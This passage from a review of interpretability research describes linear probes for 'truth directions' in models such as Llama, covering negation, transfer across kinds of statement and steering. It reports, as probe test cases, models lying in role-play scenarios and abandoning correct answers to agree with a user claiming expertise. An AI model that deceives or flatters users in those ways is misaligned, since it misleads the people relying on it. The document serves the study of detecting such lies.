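Logistic regression found a direction that worked nearly as well as t_G once the training data included negated statements. The paper's method, which combines t_G with a separate correction for negation, was right 93.9 per cent of the time on new topics, compared with 94.6 for logistic regression. On 104 replies from role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide termites from a buyer, the paper's method was right 94 per cent of the time and logistic regression 79.

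These results leave open whether true and false are antipodal. Each topic had as many true statements as false ones, so μ is the midpoint between the true and false averages, and any two points lie in opposite directions from their midpoint. A test would need statements that the model doesn't represent as true or false, such as claims about an invented city. Bürger and colleagues also didn't intervene on either direction, so they didn't test whether the model uses it. They describe truth as at least two-dimensional, because a wider variety of statements might reveal further directions. After they removed both directions, a classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities, which they took as a sign of features that correlate with truth only within one topic.

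### Truth directions of different scope

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found many more such directions. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work for nearly every kind of statement, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. They tested linear probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics.

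A probe trained on any of these worked well on the others. The probes scored close to chance on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

Probes trained on the second kind did worse than chance on ordinary statements, with an AUC of about 0.28. This resembles the problem with negation. The instruction reverses the relation between literal truth and the label, so a probe that relies partly on literal truth learns that relation backwards. A single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the domains did well on each. The failures therefore do not show that a general direction was missing, just as the failure on negated statements did not show that t_G was missing.

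Cosine similarity between probes accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in how well they transferred across pairs of domains, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test data accounted for 98 per cent. The weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' projections, so it measures how similarly they score the test statements. The hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all of their variance lies in fewer than 100. Two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions where the data hardly vary and still classify statements the same way. A low cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that a model has two separate concepts.

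Ying and colleagues isolated directions of different scope by removing them in turn. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance elsewhere. These domain-specific directions may not concern truth, however. A language model wrote most of the statements, and the researchers acknowledge that its false statements could differ from its true ones in some incidental way.

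*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared truth axes for different categories of fact across fourteen small language models. The axes were arranged similarly relative to each other in every pair of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for unreliable measurement. This is a reason to think that the separate axes aren't all accidents of the data. The arrangement was absent from the input embeddings, so later layers must create it.

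Training a model to act as an assistant also appears to change how its truth directions relate to each other. In base versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected lies told to please the user with an AUC of 0.74. In the versions trained for chat, the AUC fell to 0.59 and 0.62.

The general direction was good for detecting truth but not for steering the model towards it. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much the model favoured the correct answer over a wrong one of the same type. On average, domain-specific directions raised the log of the probability ratio by 0.05 (about 5 per cent in the odds), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about 7 per cent), so neither kind gave much control. The general direction may have done worse because it mixes factual truth with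 lying to please the user, and these questions tested only facts. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the general direction is a combination of specific ones and only the specific ones affect what the model writes.
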